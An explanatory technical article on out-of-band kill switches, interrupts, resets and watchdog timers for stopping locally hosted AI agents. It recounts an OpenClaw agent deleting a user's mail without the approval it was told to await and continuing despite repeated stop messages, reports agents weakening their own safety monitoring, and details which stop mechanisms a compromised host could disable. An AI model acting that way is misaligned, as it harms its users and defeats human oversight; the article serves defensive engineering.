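# Out-of-band kill switches and hardware interrupts for locally hosted AI agents

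## Why a stop command can fail, and what out-of-band means

An out-of-band kill switch stops a computer without relying on the computer's own software. The simplest example is pulling the mains plug. Engineers have built many others, including reset circuits, remotely controlled power outlets and the small management computers on server boards, mostly to deal with crashed servers and dangerous machinery. These devices now matter for locally hosted AI agents, which are AI programs that act through tools such as a command line or an email account and run on a machine controlled by the user or their organisation. The model an agent calls may run on that machine or in a distant data centre, but the agent's actions start from the local machine, so the owner can in principle stop them there.

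OpenClaw is a widely used open-source agent of this kind. Its GitHub repository had passed 360,000 stars by May 2026, according to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026). It works in a loop in which the model picks an action, a tool carries it out, and the model reads the result and picks again. *ASTELD* (2026), a classification scheme for autonomous agents, notes that the loop has no limit on the number of rounds by default. It runs until the agent reaches its goal or the user steps in, so it is important that the user can step in.

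### The OpenClaw inbox incident

In February 2026 Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, was running the OpenClaw agent on a Mac mini, a small desktop computer. She had tried it on a test inbox for weeks without trouble. She then had it work on her real inbox and told it to suggest what to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she approved. The agent began deleting mail anyway, when Yue had only her phone with her.

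Willison's weblog (2026) reproduces Yue's posts about what followed, including a screenshot of the chat. At 6:00 pm she asked the agent what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. Throughout the exchange the agent kept issuing commands, including one to trash everything older than 15 February that was not on a keep list. "I had to RUN to my Mac mini like I was defusing a bomb," Yue wrote. There she killed the relevant processes by hand, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*.

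Accounts of the damage differ. Goldman (2026) reported in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* that the agent deleted the entire inbox. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reported that it deleted hundreds of emails, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt to delete.

Yue attributed the failure to compaction. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and a long session eventually fills it. OpenClaw then replaces the older part of the conversation with a short summary and keeps the recent messages whole, as OpenClaw's *Compaction* explains. The real inbox was large enough to trigger this step, and by Yue's account the summary dropped her instruction to wait. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026) calls this fault "instruction amnesia" and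 gives the example of a summary that omits "Do not delete any emails". Yue was not certain that compaction was the only cause. She had earlier removed every "be proactive" line she could find from the agent's instruction files, but she told another user that she might have missed one.

Compaction can explain why the agent started deleting, but not why it continued, because Yue's stop messages were the newest in the conversation and compaction leaves those alone. The more likely cause is that OpenClaw treats only certain exact phrases as abort commands and passes everything else to the model as ordinary text. Tom's Hardware reported that commenters told Yue a plain "stop" was on the list. None of her messages consisted of that word alone. A test version numbered 24 February, a day after her post, added "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" to the list; the release notes from OpenClaw (2026)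 do not mention her. The current list, in OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run*, also includes "stop don't do anything".

An undated copy of OpenClaw's documentation, in the openskynet repository, gives a different default from the current one for messages that match no stop phrase. Under that default, OpenClaw holds new messages and delivers them together after the current run ends. If it applied in February, Yue's orders were queued behind the deletions.

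### The layers beneath a stop message

A longer list of stop phrases helps only if everything else between the phone and the machine works. A stop message depends on a chat channel, then on the agent program and the operating system, firmware and hardware beneath it.

A stop command sent by chat depends on the phone's signal, the messaging company's servers and the internet connection of the host, which is the computer and operating system the agent runs on. An outage in any of these blocks the message, and so does an expired login. The sender may not notice, because a message that appears as sent on the phone may not have reached the running agent, as OpenClaw's *Steering queue* states explicitly.

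Once the message arrives, the agent program has to act on it. OpenClaw's *Slash commands* describes a component called the Gateway that handles chat commands, and its *Command queue* describes a queue inside the program where messages to the agent wait. If that program freezes, the code that would carry out the stop freezes too. A working program can also be slow to stop. By default, OpenClaw now feeds a new message to the model mid-run, but a tool that is already running normally finishes first, and if the model has launched several tools in parallel, all of them finish. A plain-language request to stop that arrives this way does not confirm that the run has stopped, whereas the recognised stop commands use a separate cancellation path and report the result. Commands that the agent has left running in the background must be stopped separately, and OpenClaw advises the user to ask the agent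 to kill them, which is less reassuring when the agent itself is misbehaving.

Yue's stop worked through the operating system, which can end a program without the program's cooperation, so it did not depend on how the agent interpreted her messages. This method fails when the operating system has hung, or is so short of memory that nobody can open a window to give the command. A process waiting on a faulty device may not end until the wait does. Killing the agent can also leave commands it started still running, and many systems have a service manager that restarts programs when they exit, which may restart the agent.

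Firmware is the code stored on the machine's chips that starts it up and manages its power states. The power button on an ordinary PC shows its role. A brief press normally sends the operating system a request to shut down, which won't work if the system has hung. Holding the button for several seconds cuts the power without involving the operating system. Firmware can also undo a stop. A common setting turns the machine back on when mains power returns, and on many machines software with administrator rights can change such settings.

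The lowest layer is the hardware, where a stop means cutting power or resetting the chips. The software above it can't prevent this, but a hardware stop can still fail. A laptop battery or backup supply keeps the machine running after someone pulls the plug, a relay can stick closed, and someone can pull the wrong cable in a rack of similar machines.

In *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Hall quoted Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the RAND Corporation, who called a local cutoff "probably technically trivial" and said, "You literally unplug a cable." Vermeer was contrasting this with the near-impossible job of stopping an AI system worldwide, and he is surely right that a local cutoff is easier. For a single machine, the difficulty lies mostly in who can reach the cable, how they know when to pull it, and whether the agent has already passed work to other computers. Even a perfect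 stop on the Mac mini could not have undone a deletion that the mail provider had already carried out.

### In-band and out-of-band

An in-band stop passes through the host's operating system, software or ordinary network connection, while an out-of-band stop passes through hardware and connections that work without the host's software.

Whether a stop is in-band depends on what it must pass through to take effect, not on where it is sent from. Yue sent her messages from a phone in another place, but they were in-band because they could take effect only through the Mac mini's network connection and the OpenClaw program. When she ran to the machine, her stop was still in-band, because she killed the processes through the operating system, which happened to still be working. A remote login from a second computer is in-band for the same reason. Pulling the plug is out-of-band, and so is a power-off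 command to a server's baseboard management controller, a small separate computer on the server board that can control the power even when the server has hung.

A single device can provide both kinds of stop, such as a power button, which is in-band when pressed briefly and out-of-band when held down. Whether a stop is out-of-band also depends on what counts as the host. Many people run an agent inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer that a real one runs as a program. Shutting down the virtual machine from the real computer is an improvement because it bypasses the agent's operating system, but the command still relies on software on the same physical computer. The stop is therefore in-band if the agent or an intruder escapes the virtual machine, or if the real computer hangs.

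### Hung, wrong or compromised

How much of this an owner needs depends on what has gone wrong, and there are three cases to plan for.

The program may have hung, meaning that it has crashed or is waiting for something that will never come, and no longer responds. Nothing opposes the stop command, but the program can't act on it, so any method that needs the program's cooperation fails. A simple timer can easily detect the lack of response without a person.

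Or the program may be working properly but doing the wrong thing, as in Yue's inbox. Every health check then passes, so a device that checks only whether the program is running won't detect the problem. A person or a separate monitor has to judge quickly that the activity is harmful. ClawBeat's *'I broke something'* (2026) relays a report of a coding agent that deleted 48,000 files in about 100 seconds. At that rate, an agent could have deleted more than 80,000 files in the three minutes between Yue's first and last messages. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal study of how people halt automated systems, describes six failure scenarios, including one of this kind in which an agent sells off an investment portfolio before its owner can react.

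The hardest case is a host where an intruder has gained administrator rights or the agent itself has ended up with more authority than its owner intended. OpenClaw-style agents are exposed to both risks because they can install add-ons written by strangers or modify their own code. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* describes them as a prime target because they hold passwords and access keys. Agents can also weaken safeguards themselves. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents running on its models had weakened the company's internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, as reported in ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). An intruder or agent with administrator rights can alter every in-band safeguard on the machine, including the screen that reports whether the safeguard worked. Unlike a hung host, a compromised one may look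 normal.

### The parts of a stop, and what to ask of them

Every stop has four parts. The trigger is the decision or event that starts it, the path carries the signal, the actuator halts the machine, and the confirmation is the evidence that the machine has halted. It helps to consider these parts separately because a design can be excellent in one and useless in another.

Triggers fail for human reasons as often as technical ones. In one scenario in *The Law of Stop*, a pilot could abandon an unstable landing approach and try again, as the rules require, but continues anyway. In another, the person best placed to act lacks the necessary permissions, and the system has no stop that anyone can press, like the red button on an escalator or an industrial emergency stop. Vermeer told Hall that companies have weak incentives to use a kill switch, even when one is easy to build, because they lose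 money and competitive position by shutting down. A home user has less to lose, but may still hesitate to interrupt eight hours of work on a suspicion.

Confirming that a process has stopped is the step designers most easily neglect. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) includes a test of a harness, the program that connects a model to its tools. The testers pressed Ctrl-C, the usual keyboard interrupt, during a 30-second command. The harness immediately reported "aborted before completion", but in all three trials the command ran to its end and made its intended change.

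Three questions follow for any stopping mechanism:

1. Can software on the host disable or reconfigure it? If so, it offers little against a compromised machine.
2. Does it work when the host is dead, meaning that the operating system no longer responds? A host in that state can still hold a motor on, or recover a minute later and resume what it was doing.
3. Can someone confirm from outside the host that it worked? A report from the machine in question is weak evidence, for the reasons above.

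The table applies the four parts and the three questions to the stops available to Yue, assuming the Mac mini had no backup power supply.

| | Message from the phone | Killing the processes at the keyboard | Pulling the plug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Owner types a stop phrase | Owner enters a command | Anyone in the room |
| Path | Messaging service, host's network connection, OpenClaw | Keyboard, operating system | Power cord |
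| Actuator | OpenClaw's cancellation code | Operating system | Loss of power |
| Confirmation | Reply from OpenClaw | Process list on the same machine | Dark machine, or a power meter reading zero |
| Can host software disable it? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Does it work on a dead host? | No | No, though it works if only the agent has hung | Yes |
| Can someone confirm it from outside? | Only indirectly, by watching the mailbox | Only indirectly, by watching the mailbox | Yes |

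Pulling the plug is the best option on all three questions, but someone has to be at the outlet to do it, and Yue was not there at 6:03 pm.

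## Interrupts and resets: which signals software can ignore

Besides pulling the plug, an owner can send the machine a stop signal over a wire from a button, a timer or another computer. If the signal is an interrupt, the processor pauses its current work and runs a particular piece of code, called a handler, so the agent stops only if the handler is intact and written to stop the machine. A reset or power-off signal forces the chip into a fixed state without running any code first.

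### What happens when an interrupt arrives

Computers use interrupts constantly for routine work, such as reporting a key press or the arrival of data from the network. On x86 processors, the Intel and AMD family found in most PCs and servers, the sequence runs as follows, according to the system programming manual from Intel (2023):

1. The processor finishes its current instruction. If the instruction repeats itself, like one that copies a long block of memory, the processor finishes only the current repetition.
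2. Each interrupt has a number from 0 to 255. The processor uses it to look up an entry in a table in memory, the interrupt descriptor table, which gives the location of the handler.
3. The processor saves its place, including the address of the next instruction and its status flags.
4. The handler runs. It normally ends with a return instruction, which restores the saved state so that the interrupted program carries on.

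An interrupt by itself only pauses an agent, usually for a few microseconds. To stop the agent, the interrupt handler has to do something other than return, such as halting the processor or switching off the power.

The kernel, the core of the operating system, fills in the table when the machine starts. Kernel code has full control of the processor, and only code at that level can point the processor to a different table. An agent such as OpenClaw runs outside the kernel and can't do this directly. But an agent or intruder with administrator rights can often load drivers, which run inside the kernel and may give it control of the handlers.

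### How a kernel masks interrupts

A kernel sometimes has to finish a few steps without interruption, for example while it updates data that an interrupt handler also uses. On x86, it does this with the CLI instruction, which clears a flag in the processor. While the flag is clear, the processor holds back, or masks, ordinary interrupts. If a program without the necessary privilege tries to use CLI, the processor raises an error instead.

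Masking interrupts can distort performance measurements. *A closer look at Arm A-profile support for non-maskable interrupts* (Dall, 2022) describes a common complaint from people measuring where Linux spent its time on Arm processors. Their results showed a great deal of time in the function that turns interrupts back on, although that function is a single instruction. The measurements relied on an interrupt that was blocked while interrupts were masked and fired as soon as they were turned back on.

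Software sometimes masks interrupts and never unmasks them. Dall pointed out that kernels run to millions of lines and that third-party drivers can also change the interrupt flag. A mistake in any of this code can leave interrupts off and the machine unresponsive. An ordinary interrupt sent as a stop signal then has no effect, even if nobody has attacked the machine.

### The x86 non-maskable interrupt

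A non-maskable interrupt (NMI) is a signal to the processor that the CLI instruction does not block. It arrives through a dedicated pin or as a special message inside the machine. Engineers mostly use it to get a response from a hung kernel, and a server's management controller can send one remotely.

A non-maskable interrupt (NMI) provides less protection than its name suggests. The instruction that masks other interrupts can't block it, but the processor finds its handler in the same table as theirs, at entry 2, and that handler is also kernel code. An intruder with kernel access can change the handler or the table. By contrast, a reset or a loss of power needs no cooperation from software.

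An NMI can also fail without an intruder. Intel warns that a misconfigured table can block the delivery of interrupts. The processor also holds back further NMIs until the handler for the current one executes a return instruction, so a stuck handler can block the next NMI. Even a working handler may not stop anything, because Linux on x86 by default logs an NMI whose source it can't identify and tries to continue. An administrator can configure it to halt instead.

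An NMI is worth having for a hung machine because it often gets through when ordinary interrupts do not, but it is a poor choice against a compromised machine.

### The system management interrupt

x86 processors have another signal whose handler is outside the kernel. A system management interrupt (SMI) switches the processor into System Management Mode, where it runs code that the firmware loaded at startup. This code has higher privilege than the kernel and occupies memory that the kernel can't access, according to *x86 System Management Mode*, from the open-source firmware project coreboot. Intel processors handle an SMI before an NMI when both are waiting.

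The operating system does not detect the switch to the system management interrupt (SMI) handler. Red Hat's *System Management Interrupts* gives the example of a machine that appears to have a diskette drive but does not. When the operating system tries to use the drive, it triggers an SMI, and the handler emulates the drive.

A handler in this mode could be a good place for a stop, because an intruder in the kernel can't simply rewrite it. The weak point is the interrupt that triggers the handler, the SMI. Intel (2026) lists many causes of SMIs, including a button press, an expired timer and an attempt to write to the firmware. Many of these have their own enable bits, and all SMIs depend on a global one, so firmware has to lock these settings after making them. Bonzini, in the SeaBIOS patch *smm: complete SMM setup*, called it "a good thing to lock SMIs after enabling them". If a board's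 firmware omits the lock, kernel code may be able to turn the signal off.

The handler can have faults of its own. coreboot's documentation tells firmware developers to check any data that the kernel passes in, because a handler that doesn't could leak or overwrite its own protected memory. The Linux Foundation's *System management mode (SMM)* notes that the handler's source code usually isn't easy to consult, so the owner can't easily check it for faults. Adding a stop to the handler is harder still. Intel describes the mode as intended only for the manufacturer's firmware, so an owner would need the manufacturer's help or a board that runs firmware such as coreboot.

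### Arm interrupts: the secure world and the newer NMIs

Arm processors run phones, current Macs and a growing share of servers. Many include TrustZone, a hardware feature that separates a normal world, where the operating system and the agent run, from a secure world, which runs a small amount of trusted code. The device maker can route an interrupt to the secure world so that trusted firmware handles it instead of the kernel.

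The normal kernel can't mask an interrupt routed this way, because Arm processors generally don't let code mask an interrupt addressed to a more privileged level. Dall describes the same rule for virtual machines, whose kernels can't mask physical interrupts addressed to the hypervisor, the program that runs the virtual machines. A secure-world interrupt can also have a higher priority than an NMI in the normal world.

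On many Arm machines the trusted firmware also carries out the final power-off, so a handler there could turn the machine off itself. The maker would also have to reserve the device that sends the interrupt for use by the secure world, or the kernel might stop the device from sending it. Owners face much the same difficulty as with SMIs, because the maker supplies the trusted code and a buyer can rarely add to it.

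For many years, the main Arm family had no non-maskable interrupt (NMI). Linux imitated one by giving an important interrupt a higher priority than the rest. To block the others, the kernel raised a priority threshold that this interrupt could still pass, instead of turning all interrupts off. Arm then added hardware support in its 2021 extensions, though Dall concedes that "non-maskable is a bit of a misnomer". An operating system can have the hardware mask NMIs only while the processor is entering or leaving a handler, which makes them hard for other kernel code to block. It can also use a separate mask bit that kernel code sets and clears directly, which is what Arm expected Linux to do.

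Brown (2022), in *arm64/nmi: Support for FEAT_NMI*, proposed Linux support for Arm's non-maskable interrupts (NMIs), which he described as "in fact maskable as the name would not imply". Nearly four years later, the standard version of Linux still lacked this support. Ruan (2026), in *arm64: Support FEAT_NMI and Rework Exception Masking*, reported that Huawei's Kunpeng servers already had the hardware, but that earlier patches had tied the new mask too closely to the old masking code. Ruan posted 17 patches in July 2026 to rework that code and add the feature. Even with this support, an Arm NMI is no safer than the x86 version against an intruder in the kernel, because Linux supplies the handler and controls the mask.

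### RISC-V's stricter version

RISC-V, an open standard for processor design, has an optional extension that defines non-maskable interrupts (NMIs) more strictly. Under RISC-V International's *"Smrnmi" Extension for Resumable Non-Maskable Interrupts*, software can turn these NMIs on, but its attempts to turn them off have no effect. The specification says that a way to turn them off would have "contravened the concept of non-maskability".

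NMIs are off after every reset, which gives the startup code time to prepare for them. They stay off until that code turns them on, so an owner has to trust the firmware to do it.

The handler runs in machine mode, the most privileged level, at an address that the chip's designer chooses. On a RISC-V computer with a full operating system, firmware normally occupies this level and the kernel runs below it. If the firmware has protected its memory, an intruder who controls the kernel should not be able to change the handler. Some simple chips have only machine mode, so all their software has the same privileges. The handler is still software, and it can return to the interrupted program, which may be the agent.

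### The reset line

A reset line is an electrical input that forces a chip back to its starting state, whatever it was executing. The processor then restarts from its firmware. A reset has no handler for an intruder to replace. Intel's manual puts hardware reset in the highest priority class, alongside machine checks, which report hardware faults.

The reset button on a PC reaches the processor indirectly. Intel's datasheet for its Core Series 3 processors (2026) describes power-management logic that receives the button's signal and attempts an orderly, or "graceful", reset. With the usual filtering on, this starts after 16 milliseconds, and the logic then holds the reset for 5 to 6 milliseconds. Holding the button down does not prolong the reset, so the button can't keep this machine stopped. On many small circuit boards, by contrast, a chip stays stopped for as long as something holds its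 reset line active.

An orderly shutdown also depends on parts of the chip responding to one another. An overheated chip may no longer complete the normal steps, so Intel uses a separate signal that skips them and starts to cut the power within a microsecond.

A reset restarts the machine, which is useful for a crashed server but may not be what the owner of a misbehaving agent wants. The operating system is back within a minute or so, and so is the agent if it starts automatically. Any changes an intruder made to the disk remain. A reset works as a stop only if something prevents the agent from starting again or holds the chip in reset. The same problem applies to the watchdog timers in the next section, which commonly trigger resets.

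### The power button

The UEFI Forum's *ACPI Hardware Specification* covers both the short and the long press of a PC's power button. ACPI, the Advanced Configuration and Power Interface, is a standard for how operating systems control a computer's power.

A short press of the power button sets a status bit and, if the operating system has enabled the event, raises an interrupt. Software and the user's settings then determine what happens. OSDev Wiki's *System Management Mode* explains that until the operating system takes over power management, firmware can turn the machine off immediately on a short press, but afterwards it only records the press and leaves the response to the operating system.

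The operating system may respond to the power button by putting the machine to sleep. Sleep freezes running programs but keeps their state, so an agent can continue where it left off when the machine wakes. The response can also fail. In *Pressing the power button causes the device to freeze completely*, a 2026 discussion among Linux developers, a user traced the freezes to a change in the kernel's button driver. With an older version of the driver, the PC no longer froze, but it did not turn off either.

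Under ACPI, holding the power button for four seconds or longer triggers a power-button override, a hardware event that turns the machine off unconditionally. The specification describes this as a capability a machine can have, so some machines may lack it. Some newer designs use a "hardware-reduced" form of ACPI, which replaces the standard's fixed hardware with software alternatives. Linux uses this form on Arm machines, according to the kernel document *ACPI on Arm systems*. A long press may well work on those machines, but only if the maker built it in.

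### Which component enforces a long press

On recent Intel desktop boards, the chipset, a separate chip that connects the processor to other devices, enforces the override. Intel's *Event Input Signals and Their Usage* specifies that the chipset must not wait for any response from the processor. In the Core Series 3, Intel puts this logic in the processor package, but the override still does not depend on the cores that run software. According to another part of the datasheet, the only clock the override needs is the real-time clock, which keeps the date and time.

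Laptops often add an embedded controller, a small chip that manages the keyboard, battery and fans. If the button is wired through this chip, a fault in its firmware could affect a long press as well as a short one.

Four seconds is only the default hold time on these Intel chips. Firmware can set it anywhere from 4 to 14 seconds, and the Core Series 3 may take about 1.3 seconds more to begin turning off. Shortly after the machine has gone to sleep, the required hold can rise to 9 or 10 seconds, so that someone who keeps pressing the button to wake it does not turn it off by accident. A Microsoft setting lets a Windows device declare an override time of 10 seconds or more. In *Technical Issue: Incomplete Shutdown on HP OMEN 16-ap0038ns*, the owner of an HP laptop reported that it stayed partly powered after a normal shutdown and that a 10-second hold cut all power. It is safest to hold the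 button until the lights and fans go off.

The file-deleting coding agent in the previous section would delete roughly 2,500 more files during a 5.3-second hold.

The override is much harder for software to block than a short press. Intel's table of events shows that a short press raises an interrupt only if an enable bit is set, and it lists no such bit for the override. But the hold time depends on firmware, so altered firmware could at least lengthen it.

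Intel advises holding the power button for four seconds only when a system has locked up, presumably because this loses unsaved work and may leave a file half-written. A runaway agent is not a lock-up, but if it is deleting someone's mail, waiting would probably do more damage. The hold leaves the machine in what ACPI calls "soft off", in which the board still has standby power and a wake signal or another press can restart it. In "mechanical off", the power is disconnected.

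The table applies the three questions from the opening section to each signal.

| Signal | Who supplies the handler | Can host software disable or reconfigure it? | Does it work on a dead host? | Can someone confirm the stop from outside? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary interrupt | Kernel | Yes | No, if the kernel has hung with interrupts masked | No |
| x86 NMI | Kernel | Yes, by changing the handler or table | Often, if the handler is intact | Only if the handler turns the power off |
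| System management interrupt | Manufacturer's firmware | Not easily if the firmware has locked it | Usually | Only if the handler turns the power off |
| Arm secure-world interrupt | Device maker's trusted firmware | Not easily if the maker has also reserved its source | Usually | Only if the handler turns the power off |
| Arm NMI | Kernel | Yes, and Linux can mask it | Often, if the kernel has not masked it | Only if the handler turns the power off |
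| RISC-V resumable NMI | Usually firmware | It can't turn it off once on, but machine-mode code may change the handler | Usually, if startup code turned it on | Only if the handler turns the power off |
| Reset line | None | It can't mask the signal, though it may change the type of reset | Yes | Yes, but the machine normally restarts |
| Short press of the power button | Operating system | Yes | No | Yes, if the machine turns off |
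| Long press of the power button | None | Not through the ordinary button settings, though altered firmware may delay it | Yes, where the maker has built it in | Yes, by the lights and fans or a power meter |

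## Watchdog timers: stopping a machine that has gone silent

A watchdog timer is a countdown that resets a machine unless something restarts the count in time. Nobody has to notice the fault, so the timer suits machines that run unattended.

A watchdog timer is a counter that drops with each tick of a clock. While the software is running normally, it regularly writes the starting value back to the counter, which engineers call kicking or petting the watchdog. If the software hangs and stops writing, the count reaches zero and the circuit activates the reset line. This reset is out-of-band because it doesn't depend on the hung software. But the writes that prevent it come from the host, and they are the source of most of a watchdog's weaknesses.

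### On-chip and external watchdogs

Many processors have a built-in watchdog at no extra cost, but Ganssle's *Great Watchdog Timers For Embedded Systems* advises against relying on one except in very cheap or harmless products. Most share the processor's clock, so if that clock fails, the countdown stops too. Runaway code may also reprogram the timer. Some Texas Instruments chips let software lock the watchdog's settings, but software can easily unlock them. One Motorola chip accepted only one write to the watchdog's control register, but it let software change the address from which the processor restarts after a reset, which largely defeated the precaution.

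An external watchdog is a chip separate from the processor. If it has its own clock, it keeps counting when the processor's clock fails. A designer can wire its output to other equipment as well as to the processor. Ganssle recommends using a small second processor, which cost about fifty cents when he wrote. The simplest external chips are less useful because any change on one input line restarts their countdown, and crashed code could cause such a change by accident.

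Cutting off the dangerous equipment is not enough if the faulty code keeps running. Ganssle was present when the software crashed in a gamma-ray gauge used to measure hot steel. The watchdog closed a lead shutter over the radioactive source, as intended, but the crashed code kept running and reopened the shutter while a vice-president had his head in the beam's path.

### Windowed, question-and-answer and multi-stage watchdogs

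A basic watchdog cannot detect code stuck in a fast loop that includes the instruction to restart the watchdog's count. A windowed watchdog can, because it also resets the machine if the software restarts the count too early. Ganssle describes a Freescale chip with a mode that accepts restarts only in the last quarter of the period. With a 10-second period, the software must restart the count between 7.5 and 10 seconds after the previous restart.

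Some chips, such as STM32 microcontrollers, include both types. *Watchdogs & Recovery*, an engineer's notebook on the STM32, recommends using them together. The plain watchdog has an independent clock and catches hangs and clock failures. The windowed watchdog catches bad timing but typically runs from the system clock.

A question-and-answer watchdog sends the processor a value, and the processor must return the correct reply in time. Code that keeps repeating one fixed write fails this test. *Implementing Robust Watchdog Timers for Embedded Systems*, in In Compliance Magazine, lists challenge-response mechanisms among the features that newer requirements have encouraged, along with greater independence from the protected device. The method is good at detecting a damaged processor but does little against an intruder, who can run the host's own code to calculate the reply.

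Multi-stage watchdogs warn before they reset the machine. The first stage usually raises an interrupt, often a non-maskable interrupt (NMI), whose handler can save a record of the fault. A second stage then pulls the reset line. Ganssle objects to designs that stop at the interrupt, because a crash may have damaged whatever the handler relies on. He also rejects a chipmaker's suggestion that the warning handler should restart the count, since interrupt handlers can keep working after the main program has crashed. An agent's owner could use the warning to save logs, as long as the reset follows whether or not the handler finishes.

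### The Linux watchdog

Linux presents a watchdog to programs as a special file, /dev/watchdog. Weingel (2002), in *The Linux Watchdog driver API*, explains the basic sequence:

1. A background program opens the file, which starts the countdown.
2. The program writes to the file at regular intervals, and the kernel's driver passes each restart to the hardware.
3. If the program dies or the kernel hangs, the writes cease and the hardware resets the machine.

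By default, closing the file turns the watchdog off, which is convenient for maintenance but dangerous if the program crashes, because a crash also closes the file. Some drivers therefore require the program to write the letter V just before closing the file, and treat any other closure as a failure. With the stricter "nowayout" option, neither closing the file nor the interface's disable command will stop the countdown once it has started.

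The driver enforces the nowayout option, so an intruder who controls the kernel can get around it unless the hardware has its own lock. An intruder with ordinary administrator rights does not need to turn the watchdog off, because they can keep restarting the count. Some drivers also let a program change the timeout while the watchdog is running.

Linux also has a software watchdog, softdog, for machines without suitable hardware. It uses a kernel timer and reboots the machine through the kernel. This works when an ordinary program dies, but a kernel that has hung with interrupts masked may never run the timer. *Software watchdog*, from QNX, which makes an operating system for embedded devices, argues for the software approach because such a watchdog can respond to individual failures under program control and save records for later diagnosis. QNX still considers a hardware timer useful when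 the hardware itself locks up.

### The watchdog in a server's management controller

Many servers have another watchdog in the baseboard management controller (BMC). The Intelligent Platform Management Interface (IPMI), a standard set of commands for these controllers, defines how this watchdog works. The controller runs the countdown, so it continues even when the host's processor has stopped. A program on the host restarts the countdown. With FreeIPMI, an open-source set of IPMI tools, that program must run as root, the Linux administrator account.

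The owner can choose what happens when the timer reaches zero. openUBMC's *Set Watchdog Timer 命令详情*, documentation for BMC firmware, lists a hard reset, a power cycle, a power-down or no action, with an optional SMI or NMI beforehand. Powering down is the most useful choice for stopping an agent, since a reset normally brings the agent back. Unless someone has turned logging off, the controller also logs the expiry, which gives the owner evidence that does not come from the host.

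The host can stop the watchdog timer even when a separate computer keeps the count. The IPMI command that configures the timer also stops it unless the sender sets a "don't stop" bit, according to *System Management*, a chapter of an Emerson board manual. Both the host and a remote administrator can send that command, and the firmware project OpenBMC has tests that set and read the watchdog out of band.

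These timers can be slow. HPE's *Setting the IPMI Watchdog timer timeout* lists options of 10, 15, 20 and 30 minutes, which are reasonable for recovering a locked-up server but far too long for stopping an agent that is doing damage.

The table shows who can stop each watchdog. Software on the host can also keep any watchdog in it from expiring by repeatedly restarting the timer's count.

| Watchdog | Who can stop the countdown? | Does it work on a dead host? | Can someone confirm from outside that it acted? |
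|---|---|---|---|
| Linux softdog | An administrator, unless nowayout is on; kernel code in any case | Not reliably | By seeing the machine restart |
| Hardware watchdog, nowayout off | The program that restarts it, or an administrator | Yes | By seeing the machine restart |
| Hardware watchdog, nowayout on | Kernel code, unless the hardware locks its settings | Yes | By seeing the machine restart |
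| IPMI watchdog | An administrator on the host, or a remote administrator of the controller | Yes | From the controller's log |
| External chip with no software off switch | Someone with access to the board | Yes | By an indicator light, if the board has one |

An external indicator of watchdog resets is useful. Ganssle describes a product whose users complained only that it had become slow. A wiring fault was crashing the software up to several thousand times a second, and the watchdog was restarting it so quickly that nobody noticed the restarts.

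### A timing example

Suppose a watchdog has a 10-second timeout and the software restarts the count every 3 seconds. If the machine hangs immediately after a restart, the watchdog resets it 10 seconds later. If it hangs just before the next restart is due, almost 3 seconds of the count have already passed, so the reset comes about 7 seconds later. The delay is therefore between 7 and 10 seconds, and averages 8.5 seconds if a hang is equally likely at any moment.

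With a timeout T and a restart interval r, the delay before a reset is between T − r and T. Restarting the count more often therefore makes the average delay longer. In the example, restarting every second instead of every 3 seconds would give a delay of 9 to 10 seconds. Only a shorter timeout reduces the maximum delay, but it leaves less slack for software that is merely busy. With the example's 10-second timeout, a restart can be almost 7 seconds late before the watchdog resets a healthy machine, compared with almost 1 second for a 4-second timeout.

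Hardware may not support the exact timeout requested. In Weingel's example, a program requests 45 seconds from a device that counts in whole minutes, and the driver sets 60, so a program should read back the value after setting it. If the 10-second watchdog also has a warning stage that raises an interrupt 2 seconds before the reset, the interrupt arrives 5 to 8 seconds after the hang.

The machine then boots, and if it takes 40 seconds to start and launch the agent, the agent is running again 47 to 50 seconds after the hang. Some Linux drivers report whether the watchdog caused the last reboot, and a startup script could use that report to keep the agent off until a person has looked at the machine.

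A watchdog that keeps counting during the boot can also reset the machine over and over. If the boot takes 40 seconds, the 10-second countdown would expire before the program that restarts it was running. A designer can use a longer timeout during the boot or leave the watchdog off until the system is up, though it would then miss a hang during the boot. IPMI has separate timer settings for the firmware's startup checks and for loading the operating system.

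### Clementine: a safeguard that froze with the computer

The spacecraft Clementine mapped the Moon in early 1994 and then set off for the asteroid Geographos. On 7 May its computer hit an arithmetic error of a kind it had already handled about 3,000 times. According to Ganssle, the data it sent back became erratic and then froze. Controllers sent software resets for 20 minutes without effect. A hardware reset command finally brought the computer back, but by then the spacecraft had almost no fuel and was spinning at 80 revolutions a minute.

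The evidence suggested that the computer had locked up with at least one thruster firing. Astronomy's *Feb. 19, 1994* gives the length of the firing as 11 minutes. If both durations are right, most of the fuel was gone before anyone sent the command that worked.

Clementine had a safeguard against this, a time limit on thruster firings, but the limit was in the software and froze with the computer. The processor also had a hardware watchdog, which the project left unused over the objections of the lead software designer. Ganssle blames the loss of the asteroid mission on that decision. The software team wished they had used the watchdog, but said a simple one might not have caught this failure. They seem right, because runaway code might have kept restarting the watchdog's count.

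Aerospace Corporation's *Lessons from mistakes* credits Clementine with saving a later spacecraft, NEAR. NEAR's engineers put the thruster limit in hardware, and by this account it cut off each of thousands of unwanted firings after a computer crash in 1998. The NEAR review board's report, *The NEAR Rendezvous Burn Anomaly of December 1998* (Hoffman, Ebert and colleagues, 1999), supports only part of this account. It confirms the thousands of firings but also reports that the spacecraft lost 29 kilograms of fuel. The board traced the start of the trouble to a safety threshold set too low and a missing command, but could not fully explain what followed. NEAR is therefore weak evidence for hardware timers, but Clementine clearly shows that a time limit can fail along with the software that enforces it.

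### The Toyota litigation

One part of a program can fail while the rest keep running, and a carelessly designed watchdog will miss this. *Top two mistakes with watchdog timers* (2010) describes a 250-millisecond watchdog that a timer interrupt restarts every 200 milliseconds. The interrupt keeps arriving after the main program has hung, so the watchdog never expires. Critics of Toyota's engine software said it had a similar fault.

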